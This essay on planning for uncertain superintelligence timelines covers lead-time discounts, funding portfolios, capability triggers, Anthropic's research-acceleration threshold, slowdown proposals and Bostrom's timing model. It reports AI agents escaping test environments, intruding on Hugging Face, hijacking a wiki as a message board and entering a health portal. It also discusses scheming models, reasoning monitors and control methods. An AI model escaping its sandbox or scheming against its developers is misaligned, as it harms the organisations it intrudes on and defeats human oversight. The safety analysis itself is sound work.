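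AI can also help with safety research. If progress is slower, researchers will have longer to use AI that is very capable but not yet superhuman, but this helps only if companies assign AI to the work. Jurkovic, who worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, contrasts a company that gives 0.1% of its computing power to safety with one that gives 25%. The second company would have 250 times as much computing power for safety, whereas moving superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 gives researchers less than three times as long. The returns on extra computing power would diminish, but how much of it a company gives to safety could easily matter more than the two years.

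METR found AI weaker on tasks that need judgement than on tasks a program can check, and much of alignment research needs judgement. If that pattern continues, AI will speed up capabilities research more than safety research, which will remove some of the benefit of the extra time.

### Public concern

The public has more reason to worry than it did a year ago. Parrack lists several incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. The agents broke into the AI model hosting site Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a private portal for Australian health statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems.

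Two more years would probably bring more AI incidents and more people who have lost work to AI. Ord expects the public may feel so strongly about AI by 2035 that governments can pass laws nobody would consider today. Some of that change could come by 2029. Amodei argues that society should have a say in how companies use AI, and that public debate takes time.

But Ord sees a danger that people may stop listening to safety advocates if years pass without the dramatic changes they warned about. The danger is greater for advocates who have told the public that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 than for those who have said it might. On balance, two extra years probably help, because people understand incidents and lost jobs more easily than a missed forecast, but advocates could lose much of the benefit by sounding too certain.

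### The lead-time discount

An action does little good if AI arrives before the action pays off. The lead-time discount allows for this by keeping only the share of the action's value given by the chance that AI arrives later. If the action would be worth $V$, takes a time $\ell$ to pay off and starts at $t_0$, and AI arrives at $T$, its expected value is

$$V \times P(T > t_0 + \ell)$$

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he estimates would take about five years to have much effect. That includes planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication, and at least another year before readers do much about it. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Ord had thought AI was too close for him to write another book, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

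Suppose a project starts today and produces its results at the start of 2028. Members of the AI Futures Project gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before then. That leaves a 35–65% chance that it doesn't, so on their forecasts the project keeps 35–65% of its value. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI began in early 2029, so he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2028. On his forecast, the project keeps more than 90% of its value.

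The last column of the table shows how much better a slow project has to be than one that pays off immediately.

| Project and forecast | Value kept | Needs to be better by |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year book, Ord | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Pays off at the start of 2028, Ord | Over 90% | At most 1.1 times |
| Pays off at the start of 2028, latest AI Futures Project forecaster | 65% | 1.5 times |
| Pays off at the start of 2028, earliest AI Futures Project forecaster | 35% | 2.9 times |

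These discounts are smaller than many people assume. Ord says that someone's best option is often several times better than their second best, so he guesses that an option taking five to ten years would still be the best about half the time after discounting for AI. On Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which had a median of December 2030, a five-year book started then would have kept about half its value, compared with Ord's 80%. A very good book could still be worth writing at that discount.

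Ord and the AI Futures Project were forecasting different milestones, and neither is quite the right cutoff for a planner, who needs to know the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. If that point comes a year after TED-AI, a project that produces results at the start of 2028 is too late only if TED-AI arrives by the start of 2027. That is very unlikely on anyone's forecast, so the discount nearly disappears. If the point of no return comes six months before TED-AI, the discount is larger than the table shows. A planner's guess about the timing of this point relative to TED-AI can matter as much as the choice between Ord's forecast and Lifland's.

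The formula also represents the payoff as a single event, but many actions keep producing benefits until AI arrives, so someone who starts useful work earlier gets more of it done. The next table shows how many months of work a new recruit could do before AI arrives if recruiting or training them began in December 2026. It assumes that an experienced recruit needs three months to become useful, a newcomer 18 months and a doctoral student five years.

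| Recruit | Superintelligence at the end of 2027 | Superintelligence at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher | 10 months | 34 months |
| Newcomer | None | 19 months |
| Doctoral student, after graduating | None | None |

If the two dates were equally likely and no others were possible, the experienced researcher would do an average of 22 months of work and the newcomer 9.5. An organisation should then prefer one experienced person to two newcomers of the same ability, but not to three. If it knew that superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2029, two newcomers would be slightly better than one experienced person.

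### Which actions fit which date

The next table sorts actions by how long they take. The lead times are rough guesses. "In time for" assumes that people start each action in December 2026.

| Action | Lead time | In time for | If people start a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI inside companies | Months | Both dates | Too late for 2027, and incidents continue meanwhile |
| Basic security against theft | Months | Both dates | Too late for 2027, and nobody can undo a theft |
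| Security against the most capable states | More than 2–3 years | Parts of it for both | Probably too late to finish for 2029 |
| Alignment work with existing methods | Months | Both dates | Too late for 2027 |
| Emergency planning | Months | Both dates | Useless if the emergency comes first |
| Hiring experienced people | About 3 months | Both dates | A third less work by the end of 2029 |
| Federal legislation | 2 years or more | 2029 only | Barely in time for 2029, if at all |
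| Treaties and ways to verify them | Very uncertain | Mainly 2029 | Less chance of checking that a treaty works |
| Training newcomers | About 18 months | 2029 only | 7 months of work by the end of 2029 instead of 19 |
| Doctorates | About 5 years | Neither | No effect on either date |
| Founding a research field | About 10 years | Neither | No effect on either date |

For actions that take months, the difference between 2027 and 2029 hardly matters. People should do them now in either case, because waiting gains almost nothing and could leave the work unfinished if the earlier date is right. The case for acting now is especially strong for security, since companies can't take back a stolen model.

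Some policies also take so little effort that they are worthwhile whatever the date. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* begins with a recommendation that companies publish more about how far they have automated AI research, which would help outsiders forecast the effects of that automation. IFP recommends that government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility, and that officials track where American chips go.

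The two-year difference matters a great deal for legislation and for training newcomers. Both would take too long for 2027, but training could be finished before the end of 2029, and so could legislation if Congress is fairly quick. Someone certain that superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2027 should drop both, and someone certain of 2029 should start immediately. Nobody has grounds for such certainty, but the lead-time discount gives an answer in between. A training programme with a 50% chance of finishing in time is still a good use of money if the alternatives are less than half as valuable.

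A doctorate or new research field started now would come too late for either date, so people deciding whether to start one can ignore the difference between 2027 and 2029. Their decision depends on how likely superintelligence is to take until the 2030s. The two years matter much more to a student already in the third year of a doctorate, who could finish in time for 2029 but might do more good by leaving now if superintelligence is coming in 2027. Forethought similarly thinks that recruiting high-school students and backing candidates for junior political offices look much more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 or later, because a state legislator needs many years to rise to an influential post.

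A strategy that relies on friendly relations with today's officials may stop working in January 2029. Ord advises people who take later dates seriously to put less effort into approaches that depend on the details of today's world, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please the people now in charge.

### Preparing slow actions in advance

Governments sometimes act much faster after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A serious AI disaster could lead to similarly fast action, but only if officials had legislation ready to pass. Ord expects that people who wait for the uncertainty about dates to clear up will have time for little except knee-jerk responses.

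This makes emergency planning more valuable than it looks in the table. A group that drafts a bill in 2027, explains it to officials and works out how to enforce it may cut a two-year process to a few weeks. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the American research organisation RAND recommends writing "break-glass plans" for crises as part of a strategy of keeping options open. The AI Futures Project has done something similar for pacing. According to Against Moloch, its four policies range from an imperfect one that the government could adopt very quickly to a strong one that would need significant preparation.

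Treaties are harder to speed up. A reader commenting on *What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay on preparing for early AI, thought the United States and China could agree on a treaty in a few weeks to a year if officials and the public became alarmed enough. That seems possible for the text, but neither side would have much reason to trust a treaty without a way to detect cheating. Governments would need to know where the chips are and what companies are doing with them, and they can't invent the tools for this in a few weeks. IFP and RAND both want work on verification to begin before anyone agrees to a treaty. The time needed to develop verification is probably the best reason to start on treaties now, even for someone who expects no agreement until 2029.

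### Plans written for very short timelines

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build AI that could replace a top researcher by 2027 and refused to delay by more than three months. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, assumed no major breakthroughs in alignment, no important new treaties and no company willing to stop racing. The plan had two minimum goals:

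1. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, companies have secured their model weights to at least level four of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states.
2. The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, isn't successfully scheming, which means pursuing goals of its own while hiding them from its developers.

If companies met both goals, they could use that AI to do a century's worth of safety research in less than a year, and then use the results to make the next AI safer.

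To meet the second goal, Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep using models whose written reasoning people can read and trust, even if ordinary uses cost twice as much and high-stakes uses five times as much. Other AI systems would monitor that reasoning for signs of scheming. Companies could also train simple detectors on a model's internal activity. These would cost almost nothing to run, but engineers would have to work hard to make them catch real problems without constant false alarms. If the reasoning became unreadable, companies would have to rely on "control", Redwood Research's methods that aim to prevent harm even from a model that is scheming.

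Hobbhahn prioritized basic research less, including work on how models function internally, because relying on a breakthrough within two or three years was too risky. He also doubted that companies could reach the highest security level in that time. Some of the necessary measures take years to develop and don't feel urgent until it is too late to start.

He admitted that the plan was sketchy and partly inconsistent, since a company that refused to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay much more for readable reasoning. One reader objected that it left out governments, and proposed instead explaining the danger to senior officials, preparing emergency responses and working out what trailing companies should do if one company got far ahead. Another reader thought the plan included too little about how to align the AI in the first place, since monitoring helps only if companies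 stop using models they catch scheming.

At about the same time, Jurkovic wrote a plan for people who expected AI to be able to do 95% of remote work by the end of 2027. It divided the remaining time into a period when humans would do most AI research and a period, starting in 2027, when AI would. The main task before 2027 was to find safe ways of handing research over to AI. Jurkovic advised individuals to skip intermediate steps where they could. For example, someone planning to spend a year at an ordinary technology company to become a stronger candidate for an AI company should consider applying to the AI company immediately.

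### What became of the proposals

The call for better plans has had the most success. Hobbhahn suggested a prize, and a contest for better safety plans followed in July 2025. That year a researcher at Anthropic published the "Bumpers" approach, in which developers use existing methods to look for signs of misalignment, rewind part of the training when they find them, and try again. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a positive vision of the best course the group could come up with. Plan A gives governments a much larger role than Hobbhahn did.

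Companies have also let more outsiders see their work. Hobbhahn wanted them to discuss their plans with independent experts under confidentiality agreements. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and by the end of November he reported that the evaluators had started. This took about two months because Anthropic needed nobody's permission. Amodei also wants a law requiring the same of every leading company, but passing one will take much longer.

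Companies have made much less progress on security. According to Parrack, they are still not on track to protect themselves against attacks by states and would probably need the government's help. If full protection is more than two or three years away, it might not be ready even by the end of 2029. Hobbhahn's first goal therefore looks unachievable for AI that arrives in 2027.

The second goal is harder to judge. OpenAI's runaway agents show that companies can't yet reliably keep misbehaving AI inside its test environment, but noticeable misbehavior is different from successful scheming. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is close to the kind of AI Hobbhahn had in mind.

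Hobbhahn was right to assume that governments would not do much. Jurkovic had imagined the American government nearly nationalising AI companies in late 2026, but it got a voluntary accord instead. The reader who wanted a plan for governments also has a good case, though, because officials have shown more interest than they did in early 2025 and may soon want detailed proposals.

### Ord's warning about slow work

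Jurkovic advised people to focus on work they had to finish before AI could do 95% of remote work, since AI could do their other work after that. Ord argues in his Forethought essay that people in AI safety probably undervalue work that takes five years or more, such as writing books, doing basic research, building organisations and rising to senior posts in government.

Ord's main argument is that some slow work grows. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also nearly decided not to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AI might arrive too soon. He now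 often meets people who work on those threats because they read it.

These examples are persuasive evidence of how much slow work can achieve, but weaker evidence of how long people have left. Everyone who started a ten-year project in 2016 had time to finish it because superintelligence didn't arrive, but someone who starts one now can't count on having that long. Ord also picked his examples from projects that succeeded, and many other books and organisations from those years presumably had little effect.

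Jurkovic's own forecast gives Ord better support. By February 2026, Jurkovic's median for that level of AI had moved to the end of 2029, two years later than in the original plan. Someone who read the plan in January 2025 and turned down an 18-month training programme because they expected AI to arrive too soon would have made a mistake. They could have finished in July 2026, and even if superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, they would still have almost a year and a half to use what they learned.

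The AI Futures Project expects AI much sooner than Ord does, but its advice is compatible with his. *What you can do about AI 2027* tells readers to "act with urgency but not certainty" and reminds those who can't contribute yet that the dates are uncertain. An experienced security engineer following this advice would start work at an AI company now. A first-year student who couldn't do much by the end of 2027 loses little by preparing for a later date.

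## Planning without knowing the date

If an experienced engineer and a first-year student can both choose sensibly without knowing the year, perhaps nobody needs to know it. The argument for ignoring the exact date has four steps:

1. Nobody can know the date.
2. The most useful actions are the same for 2027 and 2029.
3. Where timing does matter, people can tie their commitments to what AI can do instead of to the calendar.
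4. Effort spent on dating superintelligence would therefore do more good elsewhere.

The second step, like the other three, is only partly true. Monitoring, basic security and emergency planning are worth starting now whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2029. A training programme or a federal law begun today, however, could be ready by the end of 2029 but not by the end of 2027.

### Ord's case for a wide forecast

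Ord accepts the first step. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that people should have "broad timelines", forecasts that spread their probability over many years, rather than short or long ones. His main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow forecast has to think that equally clever people on the other side are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although in a dispute between equals the other side does so about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

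Ord's other reason is that the experts' own forecasts cover wide ranges of dates. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years long. Ord thinks averaging the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave that year is a reasonable approach.

A forecast spread over many years can still give early dates a substantial chance. Kokotajlo now gives more than a 50% chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Someone who trusts them equally should put the chance at 35% or more, which is enough to justify urgent preparation.

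Ord worries that government ministers will hear "the experts don't know" and pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doesn't think waiting for certainty is any safer.

He wrote all this before METR's report on Anthropic, and several people think the evidence now supports a narrower forecast. Mowshowitz expects less from 2027 than the AI Futures Project does, but says it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence no meaningful chance that year.

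The November evidence justifies moving a good deal of probability into the next two years, but it is much weaker evidence against later dates. Superintelligence could still take until the 2040s if the recent acceleration was a one-off gain, if companies run short of chips, or if skill at AI research fails to carry over to other work, and METR's report settles none of these. Ord's argument also depends on experts continuing to disagree after seeing the same evidence. They have so far, with Erdil still giving a median of 2040 for full automation after METR published its report.

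So the first step holds for the exact year but not for the probabilities. Nobody can say whether TED-AI will arrive in 2027, but a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance in August and still does today has ignored important evidence.

### A portfolio, and what better dates would add to it

Ord advises communities to hold a portfolio of projects, some that pay off soon and others that take five years or more. He wants governments, academics and civil society to shift their planning towards early arrival, but does not ask the same of the AI safety field. Individuals can specialise as long as funders and career advisers monitor the balance of the whole portfolio.

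The reason to split the effort is that returns diminish. Suppose, as Cotton-Barratt did, that every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Suppose also that each project helps either if AI arrives early or if it arrives late, and that success is equally valuable in both cases. If $p$ is the chance of early arrival and the community spends a share $x$ of its budget on that case, the value of the portfolio, apart from a constant, is

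$$V = p\log x + (1-p)\log(1-x)$$

This is highest when $x = p$, so a community that thinks early arrival has a 35% chance should spend 35% of its budget preparing for it. The formula also gives the harm from dividing the money according to a wrong probability. The last column shows the budget cut that would do the same harm.

| Chance of early arrival | Chance the community assumes | Equivalent budget cut |
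|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50% | 4% |
| 35% | 65% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% |

If "early" means before 2028, the first two rows fall within the range of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts for TED-AI. The last two rows correspond roughly to the gap between that group and Ord, who gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance by then. The model is crude, since some projects help in both cases, but the pattern is believable. Planning around a probability midway between 35% and 65% loses a community little compared with being wrong about whether the next two years matter at all.

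The fourth step of the argument therefore holds for small differences between forecast dates, but not for large ones. Another month of debate over whether a median belongs in late 2027 or mid-2028 probably isn't worth a good researcher's time. METR's assessment was worth the roughly half a year of one person's work it took, because it moved Lifland's forecast by years. Commitments tied to AI's abilities also can't work without such measurements.

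### Policies that both sides support

The sharpest public disagreement about dates in 2025 was between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new technology slowly. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project in the magazine *Asterisk*.

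The two sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that today's AI should not control critical systems. They supported transparency, auditing and incident reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to build the expertise to follow the companies' work. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Both sides accepted that a very strong general AI arriving in the near future would not be a "normal" technology.

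These policies are cheap, and useful even if superintelligence is decades away. Agreement gets harder as policies get more expensive. If a policy has a fixed cost and only helps if AI arrives before 2029, it is worth adopting when

$$\frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{cost}} > \frac{1}{P(\text{arrival before 2029})}$$

At Erdil's probability of 20%, a policy's benefit must be at least five times its cost to justify it. At 50%, the lowest probability Kokotajlo would give, the benefit need only be twice the cost. They should therefore support the same policies except where the benefit is between two and five times the cost, and limits on the pace of AI development may well be in that range.

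The two camps disagree about policy as well as probability. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build powerful AI, because they fear that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. Someone could hold that view and still expect a SAR in 2027, so agreeing on a forecast would not by itself make the camps agree on policy.

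### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a commitment that takes effect when AI reaches a measured ability, whatever the date. A company might promise to tighten its security once its AI can do a researcher's job. The promise would apply as early as 2027 if the AI could do the job by then, but if that took until 2035, the company wouldn't have spent eight years paying for precautions it didn't need. People who disagree about dates can commit to the same trigger because they don't have to agree on when it will take effect.

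Anthropic has a trigger of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one of the two ways to reach the threshold for automated research is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to that, and METR (2026) also judged it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

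The other way to reach the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress across models, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the old rate. The old rate includes the fastest long stretch the company managed without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that continuing the trend would speed up progress further.

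Here is what happened in 2026 as the company approached that second condition.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's risk report |
| August | Anthropic publishes the report and puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 26 October | In its share filing, Anthropic warns that it may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the filing to add that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
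| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold |
| 6 November | Cotra argues that Anthropic has crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 does not meet it, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic amends the filing again to say that it has met the threshold |

Cotra reached that conclusion by comparing METR's findings with the wording of the policy. Of the statements made on 9 and 10 November, one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, so they don't contradict each other. Zinner found no separate announcement of the second statement on Anthropic's website.

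If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. The delay may have been shorter, because Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR lean towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But months later, the experts with the best access still could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July.

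Anthropic was not unusually slow. Soon after the first Mythos model appeared, Todd reviewed the public evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and found it too early to tell whether progress was accelerating. A trend becomes visible only after several models, and the research behind those models happens before their scores exist. METR's comments on Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, described its view on 23 September. Mowshowitz remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a reporting delay that would have seemed fine a year ago now seems long. If progress doubles in speed, a four-month delay covers as much progress as eight months did before.

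Measurement error makes the problem worse. The 95% interval around METR's 1.9x estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company with a threshold of two would have acted if it required only that the interval include two, but not if it required the whole interval to be above two. The choice between these rules should depend on what the trigger sets off. If it sets off extra monitoring, a false alarm does little harm, and the company should act on the weaker evidence. If it halts development, a false alarm is very expensive, giving the company a strong incentive to wait for proof that may come too late.

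Anthropic dealt with the delay by letting what it expects from its next models count toward a trigger. This is sensible, but such an expectation is a forecast, and outsiders have to trust it. Anthropic redacted the forecasts it had shown METR, and Zinner notes that the company did not name the models it had in mind or give a date. Contrary to the third step of the argument, triggers don't make forecasts unnecessary, because a trigger needs a forecast to go off early enough to be useful.

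### Why preparation has to come first

Suppose it takes a time $\delta$ to notice that AI has crossed a threshold and a time $\ell$ to put the response in place. If the gap between the crossing and the moment the response is needed is $G$, the response arrives in time only if

$$\delta + \ell \le G$$

If a threshold is crossed in mid-July 2026 and a SAR arrives in September 2027, one of the dates Lifland and colleagues calculated, the gap is about 14 months. If almost four months then pass before anyone declares the threshold met, about ten remain. A company could improve its monitoring in that time, but an 18-month training programme would finish too late even if the company had noticed the crossing on the first day. Slow work therefore needs a trigger at a much lower level of ability, or has to begin without one.

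Preparation helps by shortening $\ell$. If security staff have already designed and tested the stricter controls, switching them on may take days. Anthropic's plan for its own threshold includes recording all critical AI development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and by other AI systems, doing ambitious security research and systematically assessing alignment. These measures take time to set up. In the filing where it announced that the threshold had been met, the company wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

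A trigger also constrains a company only as much as the company's commitment to act on it. Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will host outside evaluators but won't slow down unless others do. The company can also rewrite the policy, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July. There may have been good reasons for each change, but a threshold is a weak constraint if the company can edit it while approaching it.

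Twenty days after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This was a real sacrifice for a company about to sell shares. But the threshold concerns AI speeding up research inside the company, which pausing releases doesn't by itself stop. Brinsa points out that a model can be helping to build its successor long before the public sees it.

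Amodei has proposed a compulsory pause of 60 to 90 days after a company trains each new frontier model, according to РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). An auditor can check this trigger, the end of a training run, far more easily than whether research has doubled in speed. But the rule would apply equally to dangerous and harmless models.

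### Plans that work in both cases

Mowshowitz thinks it is unlikely but realistically possible that people will lose control of the future in 2027, so he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that year allows. He also objects to plans that assume the decisive events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

A funder that spends its last dollar in December 2027 will have nothing left if superintelligence arrives later. A company that relies on a security programme due to finish in 2029 to prevent model theft will be exposed if superintelligence arrives sooner, unless it has cheaper protections running in the meantime. A group that drafts an emergency AI bill next spring and updates it every year is prepared for both cases.

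The test is too strict for single projects. A sensible community might want both a doctorate begun now, which can't help in 2027, and an emergency hotline staffed for one year, which can't help in 2030. The test works much better for the strategy of a whole organisation or government, where different projects can cover different dates. This approach is close to Ord's portfolio, and Mowshowitz and Ord both arrive at it even though their forecasts are about ten years apart.

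A plan can pass the test and still fail. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time. If he is right, preparing for both dates is worthwhile, but an early arrival would still be very dangerous.

### Naming a year in public

People who expect superintelligence soon also have to decide how to talk about it. A specific year gets more attention than a probability curve. *AI 2027* reached a large audience, and a minister who hears "2027" can see at once that it falls within the current government's term. An official told only that AI might become dangerous "at some point" has good reason to deal with something else first.

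Naming a year can damage forecasters' credibility if the year passes without superintelligence. Ord observes that academics who name a year may mean a median, but most people take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027 itself, because of how the press reported *AI 2027*. The public may write off the whole field, including people who never named a year.

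Good forecasting doesn't remove this risk. Someone who correctly gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 will look foolish half the time if listeners remember only "2027". Forecasters who moved their dates because of METR's report could look foolish at the same time.

A near date may also encourage people to race. A company that believes a rival will have automated its research within a year has a reason to cut corners, and a government that believes the same about another country has a reason to help the company cut them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. It is hard to tell how much public forecasts add to the pressure to race, because companies already watch one another closely and have better information than any newsletter.

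Assumptions about dates can also shape competition between countries. According to Ord, the White House considered the risk that its limits on chip exports would backfire, but was focused on short timelines. The limits would be a reasonable bet if superintelligence arrives by 2029, but a poor one if China has until 2035 to build its own chips.

If everyone who expects a SAR in 2027 keeps quiet about it, officials will hear only from people who expect it later, and will prepare too little. It is better to name the milestone and give the chance for more than one date, for example "about even odds by the end of 2027 that AI can do nearly any remote job, and a real possibility that it takes until the 2040s". Journalists may print only the first half, but the forecaster can point to the second half if the milestone hasn't been reached by January 2028. A minister who reads the whole sentence has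 reason to start preparing now and to keep some money for later.

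## Slowing AI development to move the date

A minister who takes a forecast of 2027 seriously can prepare for that date or try to delay it. Arguments about timelines often confuse these two decisions. Preparing means taking the date as given, while slowing AI down means treating it as partly up to companies and governments. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates, which assume no deliberate slowdown, alongside a call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would push those dates back.

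Most people cannot move the date, but an American president or the head of a leading AI company can act on it directly. Anyone who campaigns for a slowdown should still prepare for the possibility that it doesn't happen.

### The case for delay

The argument for delay has four premises:

1. AI companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
2. People would use the added time to fix that.
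3. Someone can enforce a slowdown.
4. The slowdown would remove more risk than it adds.

The AI companies partly accept the claim about alignment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cites uncertainty about alignment as the reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). People disagree far more about how much danger follows, and the size of the danger affects how carefully a slowdown has to be designed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a bad slowdown can't make things much worse if extinction is already 99% likely, but it can if the risk is 10% and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway.

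Extra time helps only if companies use it for safety, and they might use it for products instead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to devote a share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and to publish the results. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, but the publication rule would discourage companies from using this computing power to improve their products, since they would pay for the work and then have to share the results with competitors. Companies may still keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant. The proposal would therefore start at about 5% and let auditors approve exceptions.

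The usual objection to enforcing a slowdown is that rivals will catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capabilities. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies get much of their progress from American models and algorithms. So the United States could delay superintelligence by roughly a year on its own before losing its lead. Moving the date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 would require China to cooperate or to slow down for its own reasons.

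Cooperation also depends on verification. The Institute for Progress, writing in Noahpinion, says that even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology. If that technology isn't ready, "pacing" may mean a complete pause. The institute isn't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm that clumsy regulation could do.

A slowdown can also make later progress more sudden. If companies stop improving their software but keep buying chips, the chips pile up, and AI research can go much faster once the slowdown ends. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. For a stock of chips $C$ times as large, that means

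$$\text{speed-up} \approx C^{0.7}$$

Two more years of growth at the recent rate would multiply the world's stock of AI chips by 11 and make a takeoff about five times as fast, so one that would have lasted a year would last about ten weeks. This faster takeoff is a serious drawback of slowing down if the slowdown collapses, but a much smaller one if companies have learned to align AI by then.

Delay also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might remove, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. At Cook and Corlouer's figure of roughly 2% a year, two more years add just under four percentage points of risk. The full amount counts against delay only if superintelligence would have removed those dangers immediately. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, well-run American pacing cuts the risk of AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. That reduction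 far outweighs the added risk from other dangers, but if pacing achieved only a tenth of it, the added risk could roughly cancel the benefit.

### Bostrom's timing model

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this to argue against long delays. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. His premise is "person-affecting", meaning that only the interests of people who already exist count, so human extinction is bad only because it kills everyone alive.

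He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

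That holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let $p$ be the risk of launching today, $m_0$ the yearly death rate before launch (1 in 40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). On these assumptions, waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as the risk is falling, per year, by more than

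$$m_0(1-p) - m_1$$

At a risk of 50%, this is about 1.2 percentage points a year. The table shows how long to wait if the risk falls by the same proportion every year. It leaves out the refinements he adds later.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
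| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait achieves all it can if research is very fast. Bostrom similarly finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years unless the risk starts very high and safety research is slow.

Some of his refinements lengthen the delay and others shorten it. People should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, since most of the promised 1,400 years are far away, or if they value their first extra decade more than their hundredth. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the delay, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and can't wait as long.

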